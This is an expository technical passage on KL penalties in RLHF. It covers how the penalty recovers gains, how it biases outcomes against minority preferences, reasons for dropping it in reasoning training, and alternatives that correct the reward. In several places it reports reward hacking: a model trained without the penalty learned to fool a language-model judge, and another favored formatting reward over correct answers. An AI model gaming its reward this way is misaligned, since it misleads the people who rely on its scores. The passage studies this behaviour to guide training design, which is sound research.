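The best filter factor in a direction is f = h²D²/(h²D² + σ²), where D is the distance from the anchor to the true optimum. The available gain is ½hD², and the expected loss with this f is (1 − f) × ½hD², so the best penalty recovers a fraction f of the gain. The fraction depends only on how the true slope at the anchor, hD, compares with the standard deviation of its error, σ. If the two are equal, the penalty recovers half the gain. In the worked example, it recovers 99.9% in the steep direction and 10% in the flat one.

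Comparing the result with the anchor shows how much a remedy has recovered, as when a portfolio is compared with equal weights. In the three-response RLHF example, the best KL penalty raises the expected true reward from 0.094 to 0.107. Always giving the good answer would raise it to 1, so the penalty recovers about 1.4% of the possible gain.

Forgone gains are also harder to notice than harm. Users complain when a model starts inventing sources, but they don't know to complain about an improvement they never saw. The only way to detect a forgone gain is to try a weaker penalty and measure the true value of the result.

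### Who bears the bias

The bias is larger for some parts of the objective than for others. Suppose a canteen serves 90 younger pupils and 10 older ones, and sets a portion size for each group. The ideal portion for each group is one unit larger than its current portion, and each pupil's loss is half the squared distance from the ideal. If the objective is the average loss over all pupils, its curvature is 0.9 for the younger group's portion and 0.1 for the older group's.

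With a penalty of λ = 0.1 and no error, the younger pupils get 90% of the change they need and the older ones get 50%. Each younger pupil loses 0.005 and each older pupil loses 0.125, which is 25 times as much. If the older pupils needed a change twice as large, each would lose 100 times as much as a younger pupil. The curvature is low for older pupils because there are few of them, not because each one cares less about lunch.

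Tuning λ may not help. If the canteen surveys pupils in proportion to their numbers, the variance of the slope error is proportional to the curvature, so a common λ is the right choice. The older pupils do badly because the survey collects little information about them. Surveying more of them would justify a weaker penalty on their portion.

The anchor's faults also persist unless the objective penalizes them strongly enough. Suppose a reference policy gives a rude answer 10% of the time. Reducing this to 1% means cutting the odds of a rude answer by a factor of 11. Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, the reward model must then score rude answers β log 11, or about 2.4β, points lower than polite ones. If it scores both equally, the policy stays rude 10% of the time whatever the value of β.

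### Minority preferences in RLHF

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that the KL penalty treats minority preferences unfairly for this reason. They consider a model fair if it gives competing answers in the proportions in which people prefer them. They show that standard RLHF generally fails to do this even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly.

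Suppose someone asks for a drink suggestion, and 70% of raters prefer coffee to tea. In the usual model of preferences, the odds that a rater chooses tea over coffee are exp(r(tea) − r(coffee)) = 3/7. The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of suggesting tea over coffee by (3/7)^(1/β). The table shows how often the optimal policy suggests tea.

| Tea under the reference policy | β = 5 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | No penalty |
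|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 30% | 16% | 0% |
| 10% | 8.6% | 4.5% | 2.0% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.85% | 0.43% | 0.19% | 0% |

The policy matches the raters only when β is 1 and the reference is neutral. If the reference suggests tea 1% of the time, no value of β brings that close to 30%, because tea has the lower score, so training can only make it rarer. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the minority preference almost disappears from the model's output. Replacing the KL divergence with a related measure doesn't remove the bias, and stopping training early only partly reduces it.

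As the last column shows, dropping the penalty is worse for the minority, because the policy then always gives the highest-scoring answer, even if raters split 51 to 49. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls this "preference collapse" and credits it to Xiao and colleagues, who do prove it, although their main complaint is about the penalty itself. The problem with the penalty calls for a better reference policy, while preference collapse in the 2026 paper's sense calls for a stronger penalty or some other reward for variety.

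The evidence that collapse happens in practice is only suggestive. Xiao and colleagues drew two responses to each prompt from two models, with 1.3 and 7 billion parameters, and compared the responses' probabilities. The reference policy usually gave nearly all the probability to one of the two, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. But they note that length may explain this, because the probability of a response falls with every token. If tokens have an average probability of about one half, a response that is ten tokens longer is about a thousand times less likely, even if both responses express the same view. A test of whether minority views disappear would have to add up the probabilities of all the responses that express each view.

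Their alternative removes the reference policy from the penalty and subtracts only log π(y) from the reward. The optimal policy is then proportional to exp(r(y)), which reproduces the raters' proportions exactly but loses the protection against errors in the reward. In the three-response example, this policy would invent a source 98% of the time. It would also produce a lot of gibberish, because meaningless strings vastly outnumber meaningful ones.

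The version they tested therefore keeps the KL penalty for responses that are rare under the reference and uses the new term only for common ones. With a cutoff of 0.01, it gives the good answer 70% of the time in the three-response example and the invented source 4% of the time. Its true reward is 0.51, compared with −0.36 for the ordinary KL penalty at β = 1. So a method can stop favoring the common answers that the reference prefers while still using the reference to screen out rare ones.

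In the experiments, this version reduced the divergence between the model's relative probabilities and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for the larger model, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller one. The larger model's average response also grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and its text became somewhat less predictable. The method worked as designed, but its designers didn't ask people from any minority whether the answers suited them better.

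Proportional matching isn't always desirable, either. It makes sense for drinks and perhaps for political opinions, but if 30% of raters prefer a wrong answer to a factual question, a model that gives that answer 30% of the time is worse than one that never does.

### Training without a KL term

Some developers have decided that the KL penalty's drawbacks outweigh its benefits, at least for models that reason through mathematics and similar problems. Wang and colleagues cite two examples from 2025. Hu and colleagues scaled up reasoning with PPO and rule-based rewards without a KL penalty, and Yu and colleagues removed the penalty from a GRPO-style method. Ackermann and colleagues add the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo, but note that the Kimi team kept the penalty to stabilize training.

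Developers object to the KL penalty for two main reasons. It slows training and may not improve the result, and it discourages a model from moving far from its starting point, which learning to reason at length may require. As a rough example, if a chain of reasoning has 10,000 tokens and diverges from the reference model by 0.01 nats per token, the total divergence is 100 nats. With β = 0.05 and a penalty summed over tokens, this subtracts 5 points from the reward, while a correct answer may add only 1.

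The usual case for the penalty is also weaker when a program checks answers against known solutions. Liu et al. recommend the penalty for reward models that are noisy or misspecified, and such a program is much less prone to either problem. He et al. conclude that developers should decide task by task whether to tie the policy to a reference.

In experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, the effect of a KL penalty depended heavily on the source of the reward. When a program checked the math answers, the penalty lowered accuracy by 7.9 points for the smaller model and only 0.5 for the larger one. When a language model was the judge, the penalty raised the larger model's accuracy by 53.6 points, because without it the model learned to fool the judge. The penalty also helped at every model size when the reward came from a model trained on preferences. The case for dropping the penalty therefore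 doesn't carry over to learned rewards, even when the task is the same.

Rule-based rewards aren't entirely safe either. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on harder mathematics problems, using a program to check the answers and no penalty. After the first 250 updates, accuracy kept rising on the easiest fifth of the questions but fell by 0.9 to 2.3 points on the other four-fifths. In another experiment, the model optimized a reward for correct formatting at the expense of correct answers. Ackermann and colleagues regard both results as mild forms of reward hacking. The drops are small, and gradient regularization avoided them without an anchor, so they aren't a strong argument for a KL penalty in particular.

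### Reducing the error instead

A penalty limits the effect of an error, whereas better measurement reduces the error itself. The table compares the two in the flat direction of the worked example. All the error is assumed to be random, so halving its standard deviation takes four times as much data.

| Standard deviation of the error | Data needed | Loss without a penalty | Loss with the best penalty | Share of the gain recovered |
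|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.045 | 10% |
| 0.15 | 4 | 0.11 | 0.035 | 31% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 36 | 0.0125 | 0.010 | 80% |

The penalty can prevent harm with no additional data. Without it, the decision-maker needs nine times as much data to do as well as the anchor, and ten times as much to match the best penalty. But at the original error, no choice of λ recovers more than a tenth of the gain, and recovering more requires better measurement.

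Better measurement helps little unless the decision-maker then relaxes the penalty. The best λ falls from 0.9 to 0.025 as the standard deviation falls from 0.3 to 0.05. Leaving λ at 0.9 would give a loss of 0.041 instead of 0.010, wasting nearly all of the extra data.

The penalty also changes where measurement is most useful. Without one, a small cut in the variance of the error reduces the expected loss by 1/(2h) per unit, so the flattest direction should always come first. With the best penalty in each direction, the reduction per unit is

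½h³D⁴/(h²D² + σ²)².

The benefit of a small cut in the variance is small in very steep directions, where the choice is already nearly right, and in very flat ones, where the penalty already prevents the harm and there is little to gain. For given σ and D, the benefit is largest when the true slope hD is √3 times σ, or about 1.7 standard deviations. With σ = 0.3 and D = 1, this occurs at a curvature of 0.52, where the benefit is about eleven times as large as in either direction of the worked example.

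Measurement effort should therefore go mainly to the doubtful cases, where the estimated slope is one to three standard errors from zero. A flat direction is also worth measuring if the optimum may be far away. If D were 10 instead of 1, the possible gain along the flat direction would be 5, and its slope would be more than three standard deviations from zero.

These figures apply only to random errors. When the error is systematic, as when raters overrate long answers, a few careful ratings from people without that bias help more than many more ratings from biased raters.

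Wang and colleagues compared reward models of different accuracy as proxies in RLHF. The least accurate agreed with the gold model, which stood in for the true reward, on 73.6% of response pairs. Further training on up to 20,000 comparisons labeled by the gold model raised this to 85.7%, and a larger reward model reached 95.2%. The gold reward deteriorated most, and the training methods differed most, with the least accurate proxy. With the most accurate one, the choice of remedy made little difference to the results.

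### Correcting the reward or limiting the distance

Wang and colleagues argue against relying on the KL penalty. Maximizing a reward minus a KL penalty is equivalent to maximizing the same reward within a limited distance of the reference policy, and a wrong reward is still wrong within that distance. The penalty reduces the damage, but it "does not repair the proxy itself", and they regard it as a last resort.

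Distributionally robust regret optimization instead minimizes the worst-case regret, which in practice means changing the reward. If an adversary can alter the scores for a prompt by a total of δ points, the most harmful change adds all of them to the response with the highest r(y) − δπ(y), a high-scoring response that the policy rarely gives. Training therefore adds a bonus to the scores of such responses, which leads the policy to spread its probability over several strong candidates. The practical version divides the bonus among the sampled responses, then continues with ordinary GRPO, and adds almost no computation.

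In their experiments, the true reward peaked highest with this method. Five other remedies, including averaging five reward models, peaked at 1.00 or less, below plain PPO at 1.20. This is another case of remedies giving up possible gains, although comparing peaks undervalues cautious methods, which mainly help by limiting the decline after the peak.

The corrected reward contains no new information about the true reward. The bonus depends only on the proxy scores and the policy's own probabilities, so it hedges against errors, as the KL penalty does. Wang and colleagues prove that their method does at least as well as maximizing the worst-case reward if the proxy ranks all responses correctly and only the sizes of the scores are wrong.

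If the ranking is wrong, this advantage can disappear. In the three-response example, the proxy's error totals 10 points. With δ = 10, the exact solution gives the invented source 63% of the time, for a true reward of −2.9. Maximizing the worst-case reward gives each response a third of the time, for a true reward of −1.3. The KL penalty at β = 1 does better than both, with a true reward of −0.36, because it keeps the policy close to the reference, under which the invented source is rare.

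There are reasons to keep a KL penalty as well. Wang and colleagues set its strength to zero in every run, so they didn't test whether their method beats a well-tuned penalty or works better combined with one. They also found that every method can deteriorate once the policy drifts too far from the initial model. Even their method uses the KL divergence to set δ.

The inequality they give in support of this choice also supports the penalty. It states that the average size of the proxy's error under a policy π is at most

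β KL(π‖π0) + β log Σ π0(y)exp(|e(y)|/β)

for any β above zero. The second term doesn't depend on the policy. The expected true reward is therefore at least the expected proxy reward minus β KL(π‖π0), minus a constant, and training with a KL penalty maximizes this lower bound. The same argument applies to a corrected reward, with e(y) as whatever error remains after the correction. A smaller remaining error makes the constant smaller and allows a smaller β, so improving the reward reduces the cost of the penalty without making it pointless.
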